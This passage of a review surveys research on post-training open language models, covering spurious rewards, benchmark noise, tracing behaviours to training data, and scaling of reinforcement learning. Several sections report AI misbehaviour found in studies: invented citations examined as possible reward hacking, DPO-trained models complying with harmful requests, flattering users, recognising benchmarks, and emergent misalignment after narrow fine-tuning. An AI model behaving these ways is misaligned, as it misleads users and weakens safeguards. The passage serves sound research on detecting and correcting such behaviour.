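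*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers inside the network that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall. To choose problems for these tests, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This is a serious weakness, because a model that had only started to use Python more often would produce the same pattern. The layers may contribute to the improvement without storing memorised answers.

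### Weak baselines and noisy scores

Part of the gain from random rewards may reflect an unfairly low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the fixed text placed around a question, made the base models do much worse. They argue that much of the apparent improvement comes from the model adjusting to this format. Shao and colleagues found that even meaningless placeholder text in the prompt could raise the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model given a better prompt, which requires no training.

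*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3 per cent on MATH-500 before any extra training, with test settings tuned for each model. That is about 15 points above its starting score in the random-reward study. Against the higher baseline, the gain from random rewards would shrink from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to 14.2. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different test settings, but it suggests that correct rewards were more than twice as useful as random ones, a difference that is harder to see in the original figures.

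Hochlehnert and colleagues also measured how much scores vary by chance. A random seed determines which tokens the software draws, and changing only the seed moved scores on AIME 2024 by up to 15 points, mainly because the test has just 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, its score on a single run has a standard deviation of about 8 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation to below 3 points, and they recommend at least ten runs for tests this small.

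Hardware also affects scores. The same model's AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters, even with several seeds.

Many reported gains did not hold up under more careful testing. The developers of Open-RS, a set of small reasoning models, had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on several tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs on AIME 2024, the three Open-RS versions scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 per cent, against 28.7 for the DeepSeek model they started from. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, did improve on it, scoring 37.0 per cent on AIME 2024 and 30.3 on AIME 2025, where the DeepSeek model scored 22.3.

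The results for models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B are especially useful next to the memorisation tests.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.3 | 20.7 | 8.7 | 17.3 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9 | 22.7 | 10.7 | 30.1 |
| LIMR | 76.5 | 30.7 | 7.8 | 34.9 |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4 | 28.0 | 8.8 | 34.4 |

LIMR and Oat-Zero improved by 7 to 10 points on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this to overfitting during reinforcement learning. Memorisation could also contribute, since the base model could complete a fifth of the AIME 2024 problems.

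Results on the Minerva benchmark show that memorised problems can't explain every gain. The base model could complete only one of Minerva's 272 problems, yet LIMR and Oat-Zero roughly doubled the model's score. Some of that increase may come from format or from greater use of code, but recall of the test problems is an unlikely cause.

These comparisons still understate the uncertainty, because Hochlehnert and colleagues retested finished models and did not repeat the training.

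### Reinforcement learning on known data

The best remedy is to start from a base model whose training data are public. Ai2 built the RL-Zero version of Olmo 3 partly for this purpose. The model improved greatly on the training tasks in each subject when it was trained with correct rewards.

Ettinger and colleagues then repeated the random-reward experiment as a negative control, a run that should show no effect if the test is sound. They used the same RL-Zero problems but assigned rewards of 0 or 1 at random. Performance did not improve, which they took as evidence that they had removed the test problems from the training data.

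That conclusion needs some caution, since random rewards may fail either because a model has not memorised the answers or because it lacks a habit worth amplifying. Two Olmo 2 models had also failed to benefit from random rewards. The control does show that a gain on Olmo 3 in the same set-up is unlikely to come from the artefact seen on Qwen, which is what someone testing a new reward most needs to know.

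Because Olmo 3's training text is public, anyone can search it for a test problem instead of inferring from a model's answers whether the problem was there. The search may miss reworded or translated problems, but researchers can improve it and run it again.

Researchers can also use RL-Zero to measure how a base model's earlier training affects the results of reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues changed the data in a late stage of pretraining and then applied reinforcement learning to each version. The data determined whether the model learned to write longer and more complex reasoning. Shao and colleagues could only infer such an effect by comparing model families that differed in many other ways.

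Researchers should test methods on Olmo 3 alongside other model families, since a method might just as easily depend on some peculiarity of Olmo. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing on several families and including a run with spurious rewards as a control. For a small model, the control takes about as much compute as one more training run. It would have exposed the problem in many experiments on Qwen.

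### Reliance on a few model families

Such checks matter more when many groups start from the same models. Shao and colleagues list ten papers whose conclusions centred on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. All 21 open-weight reasoning models that Hochlehnert and colleagues list in their study descend from Qwen2.5, some through DeepSeek's distilled versions. A shared quirk in the base models could therefore make many papers appear to confirm one another.

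In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) measured this concentration across about 1,500 language models by counting new derivatives, the fine-tuned or otherwise adapted versions that people uploaded to Hugging Face. Qwen's monthly share rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Meta's Llama peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and later fell to 11 per cent.

These figures are only a proxy for research, because many derivatives come from companies and hobbyists, and the count relies on labels that name the original model. Lambert also has an interest in the subject, since he campaigns for investment in American open models. Still, his claim in Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* that researchers have done RLVR work largely on Qwen fits the lists in the other papers. He attributes the choice to Qwen's strong results in mathematics, code and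 science.

This preference can bias the published evidence. A group that sees no gain with Llama has a good reason to switch to Qwen, where almost any reward seems to work. Researchers can sometimes make a model respond better to reinforcement learning by first training it on more mathematical text. Wu and colleagues cite work in which this improved Llama both before and after reinforcement learning. But the extra text also changes the base model, so the result no longer shows how the method works on the original Llama.

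The default family can also change quickly. Mistral had 57 per cent of new derivatives in December 2023, before Llama and then Qwen overtook it. If Alibaba stopped releasing small base models, researchers could still repeat old experiments on downloaded copies, but new work would have to use ageing Qwen models or move to another family. Researchers who switched would need to repeat the important experiments on the new family before they could trust the earlier conclusions there. Even if Alibaba kept releasing finished assistants, researchers could not run experiments like R1-Zero on new Qwen models without the base models.

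## Tracing a behaviour to a training stage, an example or a model's internals

If a finished assistant invents references or helps with a dangerous request, its users can't tell whether the behaviour came from pretraining, SFT or preference training. Outsiders can narrow down the cause if the developer releases enough of the model's history. How much they need depends on the question.

| Question | What researchers compare | What they need |
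|---|---|---|
| Which training stage changed the behaviour? | Answers from checkpoints before and after each stage | Weights of the intermediate checkpoints |
| Which training examples changed it? | Models trained with and without the suspected examples | The checkpoint before the stage, the training data and the code |
| What changed inside the model? | Weights and activations before and after training | Weights of both versions |

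### Fabricated citations at each stage

Language models often cite articles and court cases that don't exist. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether post-training encourages this. Raters who don't check references may prefer answers that look well sourced, so training on their ratings could reward invented citations. That would be reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure.

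The test needed the same model before and after post-training. Companies offer closed models only in post-trained form, so outside researchers can't compare them with their own base models. Comparing a closed assistant with someone else's base model would mix the effect of post-training with every other difference between the two. Naboulsi instead used 12 open checkpoints: the base, SFT, DPO and final versions of Tülu 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and of OLMo 2 at 13 billion.

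Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before questioning any model. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third real but rarely cited ones, and a third had no correct citation. Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, which gave 43,200 answers. Software looked up the citations in databases such as Crossref and PubMed. A language model with web search then rechecked the 31,980 that the databases had not confirmed, and some that they had. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was false.

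For rarely cited works, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8 per cent in the base models to 56.7 per cent in the final models. Most of the rise occurred during SFT. Across all questions, the odds of a fabricated answer were about 10 times as high after SFT as in the base model and 17 times as high after DPO, and they did not rise further after the last stage. SFT uses no ratings or rewards, so reward hacking can explain at most the later, smaller part of the rise.

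The base models' low fabrication rates are also misleading, because these models rarely cite anything. Only 5.3 per cent of the OLMo 2 base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76.3 per cent of the finished assistant's. An answer without citations could not count as fabricated, so the base model would have had a low rate even if all its citations were made up.

Fabrication rose about as steeply for well-known works as for rarely cited ones. This contradicted Naboulsi's main pre-registered prediction, that it would rise most steeply for rarely cited works, where a model is least likely to have memorised a real reference.

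The clearest result came from changing the prompt rather than the weights. Asking for at least two citations raised the fabrication rate in post-trained models from 34.2 to 73.7 per cent. A prompt that asked for a long answer but did not mention sources produced a rate of about 45 per cent, so length explains only part of the increase. In the base models, asking for citations lowered the rate from 9.0 to 0.8 per cent.

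That fall did not hold up when Naboulsi added three more checkpoints. One was the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, whose rate rose from 47.8 to 71.7 per cent when the prompt asked for citations, much as it did in the post-trained models. Naboulsi doesn't know why. Alibaba may have included instructions and answers in pretraining, as Ai2 did in a late stage for Olmo 3, but nobody outside Alibaba can check. If it did, the base model would already have had some of the training that the comparison assumes only post-trained models receive.

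Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, such as their number and format, without data on which were real. It scored the post-trained model's answer above the base model's in 86 per cent of pairs. An evaluator who counts sources without checking them would therefore reward the behaviour, though this doesn't show that the raters behind the training data did so. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, since a model that follows instructions would also produce more citations when asked. Settling the question would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

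The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain too. One person labelled the sample used to validate the checking procedure, and a correction to that procedure raised the final figure for rarely cited works from 49.8 to 56.7 per cent.

*Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) reports an error in which telling a model that a move has failed makes it more likely to choose that move again. In a comparison of five checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, the error was already present in the base model, where the record of failure made each token of the failed move about 1.7 times as probable. SFT hardly changed this, and preference training with DPO removed most of it. Because the experiment used only one series of checkpoints, it can't separate the effect of DPO from that of the particular preference pairs.

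### The preference pairs behind a harmful behaviour

Separating the two requires changing the preference pairs and retraining the model. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) did this in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* with OLMo 2 7B, whose DPO stage used 378,341 pairs.

Their method represents both a change in behaviour and a training pair as directions in the model's activations. For a test prompt, they took one answer from the SFT checkpoint and one from the DPO checkpoint. They fed both through the SFT checkpoint, averaged the activations over each answer's tokens, and subtracted:

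**v**_behaviour = ā(new answer) − ā(old answer)

For a training pair they did the same with the preferred and rejected answers:

**v**_pair = ā(preferred answer) − ā(rejected answer)

A pair's score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which measures how closely their directions match and ignores their lengths. If the behaviour vector were (3, 4), a pair with the vector (6, 8) would score 1, one with (4, −3) would score 0, and one with (−3, −4) would score −1. A high score suggests that training on the pair pushes the model towards the new behaviour.

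Xiao and Aranguri first used these scores to look for behaviours they had not thought to test. They compared a random sample of user prompts with a random sample of training pairs and grouped those with similar scores. One group reflected a new tendency to put titles in bold, and another reflected longer replies to short greetings. A third contained harmful requests that the SFT checkpoint had refused and the DPO checkpoint answered. The DPO checkpoint sometimes complied when a harmful request came with an unrelated, harmless instruction. On 120 such prompts, each answered 100 times, 7.63 per cent of its answers were harmful, while the SFT checkpoint's rate was close to zero.

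In many of the highest-scoring pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Nobody had put these pairs there deliberately. Ai2 had built the dataset much as it had built Tülu 3's, using GPT-4o to grade answers from 20 language models.

To test whether these pairs caused the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri either removed the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs or swapped their preferred and rejected answers, then repeated the DPO stage from the SFT checkpoint. They compared their ranking with three others. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after each change.

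| How they chose the 30,000 pairs | Pairs removed | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of activations | 2.86 | 1.66 |
| Similarity of gradients | 5.78 | 2.51 |
| Toxicity ratings by a language model | 3.61 | 3.73 |
| At random | 6.67 | 4.96 |

Removing the pairs is a cleaner test than swapping their labels. Removing random pairs made little difference, so the large drop in the first row must come from the choice of pairs. Swapping the labels of random pairs, however, also lowered the rate, to 4.96 per cent, so some of the benefit of swapping does not depend on finding the right pairs. Swapping also reduced the GSM8K score from 72.5 to about 68 per cent, while removal did not reduce it.

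When the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, the activation method was less effective than the toxicity ratings. It lowered the rate to 5.13 per cent, while the ratings lowered it to 3.48 per cent. The activation method's other advantage was its lower cost, since ranking the whole dataset took about $30 of computing, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for ratings by a language model.

These results help explain why preference training can make a model less safe, as it did in Tülu 3. Razin and colleagues had shown that DPO can reduce refusals even when the labels favour refusing. In OLMo 2, by contrast, some labels favoured compliance, and removing the pairs the method identified eliminated 63 per cent of the harmful answers. Xiao and Aranguri could not test a second model family because, they say, the OLMo models are the only recent, competitive open models with the data and checkpoints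 this work needs.

### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Aranguri works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a larger team there (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict the effects of preference data before training on it. They used Dolci, the post-training data that Ai2 published with Olmo 3. Dolci's preference set has about 260,000 pairs, according to *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's shorter account of the work.

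The team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a refusal or a table. The procedure had four steps:

1. Fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on Ai2's SFT data, and train the autoencoder on the resulting model's activations.
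2. Run the preference pairs through both networks, and group features that tend to appear together.
3. Measure how much more often each group appears in preferred answers than in rejected ones, for different parts of the dataset.
4. Predict that features more common in preferred answers will become more common in the model's own answers after DPO.

Bhalla and colleagues then ran DPO and compared the model's answers before and after. Their predictions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in how much the feature groups changed (an R² of 0.9). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, with an R² of 0.58, partly because many of those kinds made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data. The test used prompts from Dolci itself, so it is weaker evidence of how the model would behave on unfamiliar ones.

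The team also planted behaviours in the data to see whether it could remove their effects. In one case, it added mentions of goblins to the training answers for 5 per cent of the prompts. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to a set of ordinary test questions, and the team's corrections substantially reduced these mentions.

The team predicted that training on the real data would weaken refusals, and standard safety tests confirmed this. In four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, DPO increased compliance with harmful requests. It also reduced refusals of harmless requests and improved general performance, so skipping the stage would have meant losing those benefits. The team traced part of the safety loss to pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused, the same fault that Xiao and Aranguri had found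 in OLMo 2's data.

Bhalla and colleagues tried several corrections. Filtering removes the suspect pairs. Reward shaping keeps the pairs and changes the reward:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ s(x, y)

Here *s* measures how strongly an answer shows an unwanted concept, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The same kind of term can instead add a bonus for a wanted concept, such as refusing a harmful request. A bonus can make refusals stronger than the data alone would, whereas filtering can only stop the model from learning unwanted behaviour. Reward shaping was the only correction that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests across the four models without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. It kept much of the improvement in general performance.

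Narrower behaviours were harder to correct. DPO had also made the model flatter users who asked odd physics questions, write questionable fan fiction, recognise which benchmark a question came from, and invent web links on sensitive subjects. The corrections reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and Goodfire describes even that as partial. The mathematics relies on concepts being independent, which often isn't true. When the team tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the model usually produced fewer tables and emojis as well.

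Ai2 (2026) says this work required the individual preference pairs, intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and evaluations. It quotes Leon Bergen of Goodfire as saying that the team "didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed to a particular effect". Both organisations have an interest in this account, since Goodfire is building the method into a product and Ai2 promotes fully open models. But the pairs and the Olmo checkpoints are public, so others can check the main claims.

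Tracing a behaviour to particular examples may also work better for refusals than for most behaviours. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, an Alignment Forum post, describes experiments on the SFT stage of Olmo 3 7B that used a 1 per cent sample of the data. Many behaviours reappeared even when the training examples covered only coding or only reasoning, with refusal the main exception. The post's tentative explanation is that almost any such training shifts the model into acting as an assistant, which brings those behaviours with it. If that explanation is right, many behaviours may not be preventable by removing a small set of examples.

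### How DPO reduced toxic text in GPT-2

Training can change what a model writes without removing its ability to write something else. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied this by examining the internals of OpenAI's GPT-2 medium before and after DPO made it less toxic.

Each of the model's 24 layers contains a block that adds information to the hidden vector **x**, which represents the text so far. The block has 4,096 pairs of vectors, and its output is

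Σ_i f(**x** · **k**_i) **v**_i

The key vector **k**_i determines when a pair becomes active, and the value vector **v**_i is what the pair then adds. The function *f* leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. Suppose a key is (1, 0). If **x** is (2, 1), the dot product is 2 and the block adds about 1.95 times the value vector. If **x** is (−1, 1), the dot product is −1 and the multiplier is about −0.16.

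Lee and colleagues first looked for value vectors that promote toxic language. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations for about 560,000 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. They searched the model for value vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Several of these raised the probability of insults and obscenities. When they subtracted one of these vectors from the hidden vector as the model generated text, the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.305. This showed that the vector influenced the output and did not merely correlate with it.

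The researchers made 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences for DPO and marked the non-toxic one in each pair as preferred. Training on these pairs reduced the toxicity score to 0.208 and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

The weights had barely changed. Every part of the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, and the toxic value vectors were still there, but they were activated less strongly. Tiny changes across many earlier value vectors together shifted **x** consistently away from the region where the toxic keys respond. Lee and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to bypass the toxic vectors but could still produce toxic text, which a further test confirmed. They suggest this is why safety training can be fragile.

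The evidence for the bypass is good in this model, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in toxicity came from weaker activation of the toxic vectors and how much from other changes. GPT-2 medium is also a small base model, and avoiding offensive words is much simpler than judging whether a request is dangerous. In a larger model, OLMo 2 7B, Xiao and Aranguri found that activations for harmful answers before and after DPO had cosine similarities of 0.89 to 0.96. This fits the general picture, but similar activations don't establish that any particular ability survived.

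Naboulsi tested whether probes could also detect fabricated citations from the activations of Tülu 3 8B. A probe trained to tell true statements from false ones did no better than chance on citations. A probe trained directly on citations ranked a fabricated one above a real one 89 per cent of the time, on questions it had not seen. The activations therefore differ between real and fabricated citations, but this doesn't mean the model represents a citation as false. The first probe's failure also shows that a probe can easily detect something narrower than its label suggests.

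### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task could make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Their strongest result came from a closed model that they fine-tuned through its developer's API. Using the API let them study a more capable model than most outside groups could train, and provided evidence that the effect could occur in a commercial system. But the API returned only text, so they could not examine what had changed inside the model.

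Open models allowed other groups to repeat the finding and study its mechanism. Turner and colleagues produced small open-weight test cases later in 2025. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three versions of one base model, fine-tuned separately on medicine, finance and sport. On 168 prompts outside those subjects, with eight answers to each, the medical version gave misaligned answers 26.8 per cent of the time, the financial version 34.5 per cent and the sports version 27.3 per cent.

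A second measurement depended on access to the weights. For fixed pairs of answers, one misaligned and one acceptable, the researchers calculated how much fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the misaligned answer relative to the acceptable one. On ten validation pairs, the average shift was 0.29 for the medical and sports versions and 0.30 for the financial one, and nine of the ten shifts were positive in each version. The medical version had written all the answers, yet the shifts in the other two were about as large. This fits the idea that different kinds of narrow training produce a common change, but ten pairs is a small sample, and similar behaviour can come from different internal mechanisms.

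Behaviours in test cases like these can also be easier to detect than they would be in an ordinary assistant. Xiao and Aranguri cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually strong traces in a model's activations. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) examines this with harmless quirks, such as a tendency to mention Italian food, in OLMo 2 1B. In one version, the quirk was part of the model's normal preference training and affected about 1.2 per cent of the data. In another, the researchers added it by fine-tuning after DPO. They conclude that how easily researchers can interpret a quirk depends strongly on how the model acquired it. An explanation of emergent misalignment in a narrowly trained model may therefore be correct for that model without describing how misbehaviour arises in ordinary post-training, where the harmful examples are a small part of a large and varied dataset.

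## Whether findings on open models hold for the most capable systems

Researchers who test a post-training method on small open models often suggest that it could improve the strongest systems too. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), for instance, says that its reinforcement learning method may speed up post-training for frontier models, though its experiments used only publicly available models. Readers can check part of this claim, because some developers name the outside methods they have adopted, changed or rejected.

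### Outside methods in developers' reports

Within about a year of DPO's introduction, Meta had used it on the Llama 3 family, whose largest model has 405 billion weights. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes running DPO after SFT, mostly on answers from the best models of the previous training round, so that the pairs resembled what the current model would write. Meta left formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends an answer, out of the loss because including them could make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly. It also added an SFT term with a coefficient of 0.2, an idea it credited to earlier research papers, partly to keep preferred answers from becoming less probable. According to the review *LLMs4All* (2025), Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less computing for large models and performed better.

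*Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mistral used an online form of DPO on models with 3, 8 and 14 billion weights. For each pair of answers the model writes, a reward model estimates the probability that each is better. Ordinary DPO treats one answer as the winner, while Mistral counts both possible results in proportion to their estimated probabilities, so a narrow preference has less effect than a clear one. Mistral automatically treats an answer that gets stuck in an endless loop as the loser.

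Mistral found that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than SFT alone or DPO on fixed pairs. Ai2 had abandoned online DPO while developing Tülu 3 because it did little for mathematics, which is a different test from matching human preferences. Mistral also applied online DPO to its reasoning models after GRPO, and chat scores rose substantially for the two larger models. The smallest showed no significant gain on public benchmarks, although it did better in Mistral's internal human evaluations.

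Two reports from early 2026 describe much larger models. Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) covers a model with 744 billion weights. Its reinforcement learning starts from GRPO and uses DAPO's clipping limits. Z.ai also added IcePop, which ignores a token if its probability in the training software differs by more than a factor of two from its probability in the software that generates answers.

GLM-5's last stage is on-policy distillation, in which the model writes an answer and a teacher model scores every token of it. The teachers are earlier checkpoints of GLM-5, and the aim is to recover skills that later training had weakened. The advantage of a token is

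*A* = log [π_teacher / π]

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is +0.69 and training makes the token more probable. If the probabilities are reversed, the advantage is −0.69. Z.ai credits several sources for the method, including the MiniLLM paper and a post by Thinking Machines Lab. DeepSeek-V4 uses a version that compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

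The other large model is Composer 2, which the software company Cursor built for its coding product from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion weights. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) credits Dr. GRPO for the decision to drop GRPO's divisions by answer length and by standard deviation. Dividing by standard deviation is risky for Cursor because its rewards cover coding style and effort as well as correctness. If every answer in a group is correct, but half score 1.00 and half 1.01 because of small differences in style, the standard deviation is 0.005. GRPO would then give advantages of −1 and +1, as large as if half the answers had been wrong.

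Cursor also considered ignoring answers cut off at the length limit, the change that had added 6 points in the DAPO experiment. It saw no benefit at small scale and left the change out.

These reports show that methods from outside research are used in very large training runs. They are weaker evidence that the methods are better than the alternatives, since GLM-5 keeps both of the divisions that Cursor removed and both developers report good results.

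All these developers either release weights or started from weights someone else had released. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about the post-training of their leading models to show whether they use DPO, Dr. GRPO or anything derived from them. Their researchers can read the same papers, so outside work may well influence them, but nobody outside can measure how much. In a 2026 interview with Turing Post, Lambert said that academic research had lost influence over how the science develops. He still expected open models to drive the next decade of AI research, because they allow a kind of exploration that companies can't easily support.

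### Adapting delta learning to a full training run

Delta learning has the most detailed public account of how a method gets from a paper to a finished model, because Scott Geng worked on both the original experiments and Olmo 3. In the July 2026 lecture, Geng and Lambert describe the changes the method needed. It originally paired an answer from a small model with one from an even smaller model. The Olmo 3 team kept some such pairs. For the rest of the data, a judge compared answers from a pool of models. The team made sure the pool included weak models and used the worst answer as the rejected one.

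The team then ran into problems that the original experiments had not covered. Some trained models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Others scored better on hallucination tests but seemed to the team to hallucinate more, which the team attributed in its slides to a bias towards length. The team also had trouble finding the right mix of prompts.

An academic paper can treat preference training as a separate experiment, but at Ai2 it was one stage of a pipeline whose stages were all changing at once. The team couldn't choose an SFT checkpoint by its score alone, because that score didn't reliably predict the result after DPO. At larger scale, training also failed for reasons unrelated to preferences, and the team had to fix how processors communicated, how the software divided the model among them and how it calculated the model's outputs.

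The principle still held after all this, and Hugging Face arrived at a similar data recipe for its SmolLM3 model. But copying one part of the recipe may achieve little. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), pairs from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, the combination that Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3 Think, raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2 model by only 0.17 points. A mixed dataset from OLMo 2 raised it by 3.18 points.

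### Private environments and long tasks

Many published experiments on reinforcement learning use mathematics problems with one short answer. Leading developers also train agents, which may read files, run commands and edit code for many steps before they receive a reward. Training agents requires environments, such as a working copy of a software project with tools and tests.

Z.ai built more than 10,000 environments from real software projects, and others for command-line work and web searches. It also developed mathematics and science questions with outside annotation companies. Cursor trained Composer 2 in an imitation of its own product and tested it on tasks from its engineers' working sessions. The median solution to these tasks changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two versions of SWE-bench, a public coding test. The median length of the instructions is 390 characters,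 compared with 1,185 or more in the public tests.

A method that works on short, fully specified problems may fail on vague requests that take hours to complete. Outside researchers can't easily check this, because few have suitable tasks. Lambert told Turing Post that closed laboratories had invested heavily in training environments while open groups were only starting to build shared ones. He said Ai2 might have to spend millions of dollars on data for skills that closed laboratories care about.

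Long tasks also create technical problems that may never arise in a short experiment. Some attempts take much longer than others, and processors sit idle if each training step waits for the slowest. Developers therefore train the model while it is still generating attempts, so some tokens come from outdated weights. Cursor reduces this mismatch by loading new weights into the model partway through a task.

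The architecture of the largest models adds further complications. For each token, a small component of GLM-5 selects the 2,048 most relevant positions in the earlier text, and the model uses only those. Z.ai found that some fast versions of the selection software could give different results for the same input. With these versions, performance collapsed after only a few steps of reinforcement learning. A slightly slower version that always gave the same result solved the problem. An ordinary 7-billion-weight model has no such component, so someone training one would have no reason to look for this fault.

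Conclusions from small models may also change at larger scale. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook trained ones when both had many attempts. Cursor reports that Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose throughout training, and takes this as a sign that the model learned to solve more problems. Cursor's model, tasks and length of training were different, so its result doesn't refute the earlier finding, but it does suggest that generalising from that finding to the largest training runs is risky.

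### Speed and ceiling in reinforcement learning

The best public evidence on whether small experiments predict large ones comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, working mainly at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems. The researchers kept 1,000 problems out of training and regularly measured how often the model solved them, with 16 attempts at each.

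They then fitted a curve to each run:

*R*(*C*) = *R*_0 + (*A* − *R*_0) / (1 + (*C*_mid / *C*)^*B*)

*R*(*C*) is the success rate after an amount of computing *C*, and *R*_0 is the starting rate. *A* is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited computing. *C*_mid is the amount of computing needed for half the possible gain, and *B* determines how steeply the curve rises.

An invented example shows why ceiling and speed need separate measurements. Methods P and Q both start at 0.30 and have a *B* of 1. P has a ceiling of 0.60 and a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours, while Q has a ceiling of 0.70 and a midpoint of 8,000 GPU-hours.

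| GPU-hours | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 8,000 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 32,000 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

A university group that stopped at 8,000 hours would recommend method P, while a company planning a much longer run should choose method Q. Khatri and colleagues found real cases of such reversals. For example, small batches did better early in training, but larger batches later overtook them.

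They began by changing one choice at a time in a basic recipe similar to GRPO, with DAPO's clipping limits. They also varied batch size, answer length and model size in their improved recipe. The main results were:

| Choice | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| CISPO or GSPO loss instead of DAPO's | Much higher | CISPO faster in a later test |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Not the main effect |
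| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
| Longer answers | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger model | Much higher | Faster |
| Generating answers continuously during training | Similar | Much faster |
| How the software averages the loss | Small | Some |
| Dividing advantages by a standard deviation | Small | Small |

Unlike GRPO and DAPO, the winning loss, CISPO, keeps using the gradients from tokens that reach the clipping limits. It caps the ratio that multiplies them, so every token still contributes to the update.

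Arithmetic precision matters because the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities. The loss uses the ratio of these probabilities, so rounding errors directly affect training. A group could easily mistake the damage for a weakness in its method.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and then reversed them one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Most of these runs had similar ceilings and differed mainly in speed. Even the run that went back to DAPO's loss reached about the same ceiling, though more slowly. The effect of a choice therefore depended on the rest of the recipe, and the division between choices that affect the ceiling and those that affect speed is less firm than it first appears. The paper's summary lists the choice of training questions among those that mainly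 affect speed, but in one of the paper's own tests, dropping questions that had become too easy raised the ceiling.

Outside researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, or to remove that step, as Dr. GRPO does. The study compared the two and found similar results. The opposite choices Cursor and Z.ai made may therefore matter less than the theoretical argument suggests, at least when rewards depend only on correctness.

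The team also used the curves to predict later results. From the first 50,000 GPU-hours of its longest run, it closely predicted the result at 100,000. In principle, researchers could use this approach to compare methods without training each one to its limit. But the team generally left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours because early results made the fits unstable, and most of its predictions extended only to twice the computing used for the fit. The median project in the survey by Hao and colleagues would have about 11,700 GPU-hours if its four processors ran nonstop for four months, which is less than one of the 16,000-hour comparisons used.

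A later study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), gives another reason for caution. It found that success usually levels off only late in training, and most groups can't train for that long. A formula in which success rises with the logarithm of computing, with no ceiling, also fitted the observed part of the runs very well. A short run may therefore not show where the ceiling is, or whether there is one. Predictions were reliable up to about twice the observed computing for mathematics, but varied more for coding and planning.

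Outside researchers can still find methods that work at larger scale, as DPO and Dr. GRPO show. A small experiment is good evidence that a method can work, but much weaker evidence that it will outperform other methods in a run a hundred times as long.

### Which releases help outside researchers

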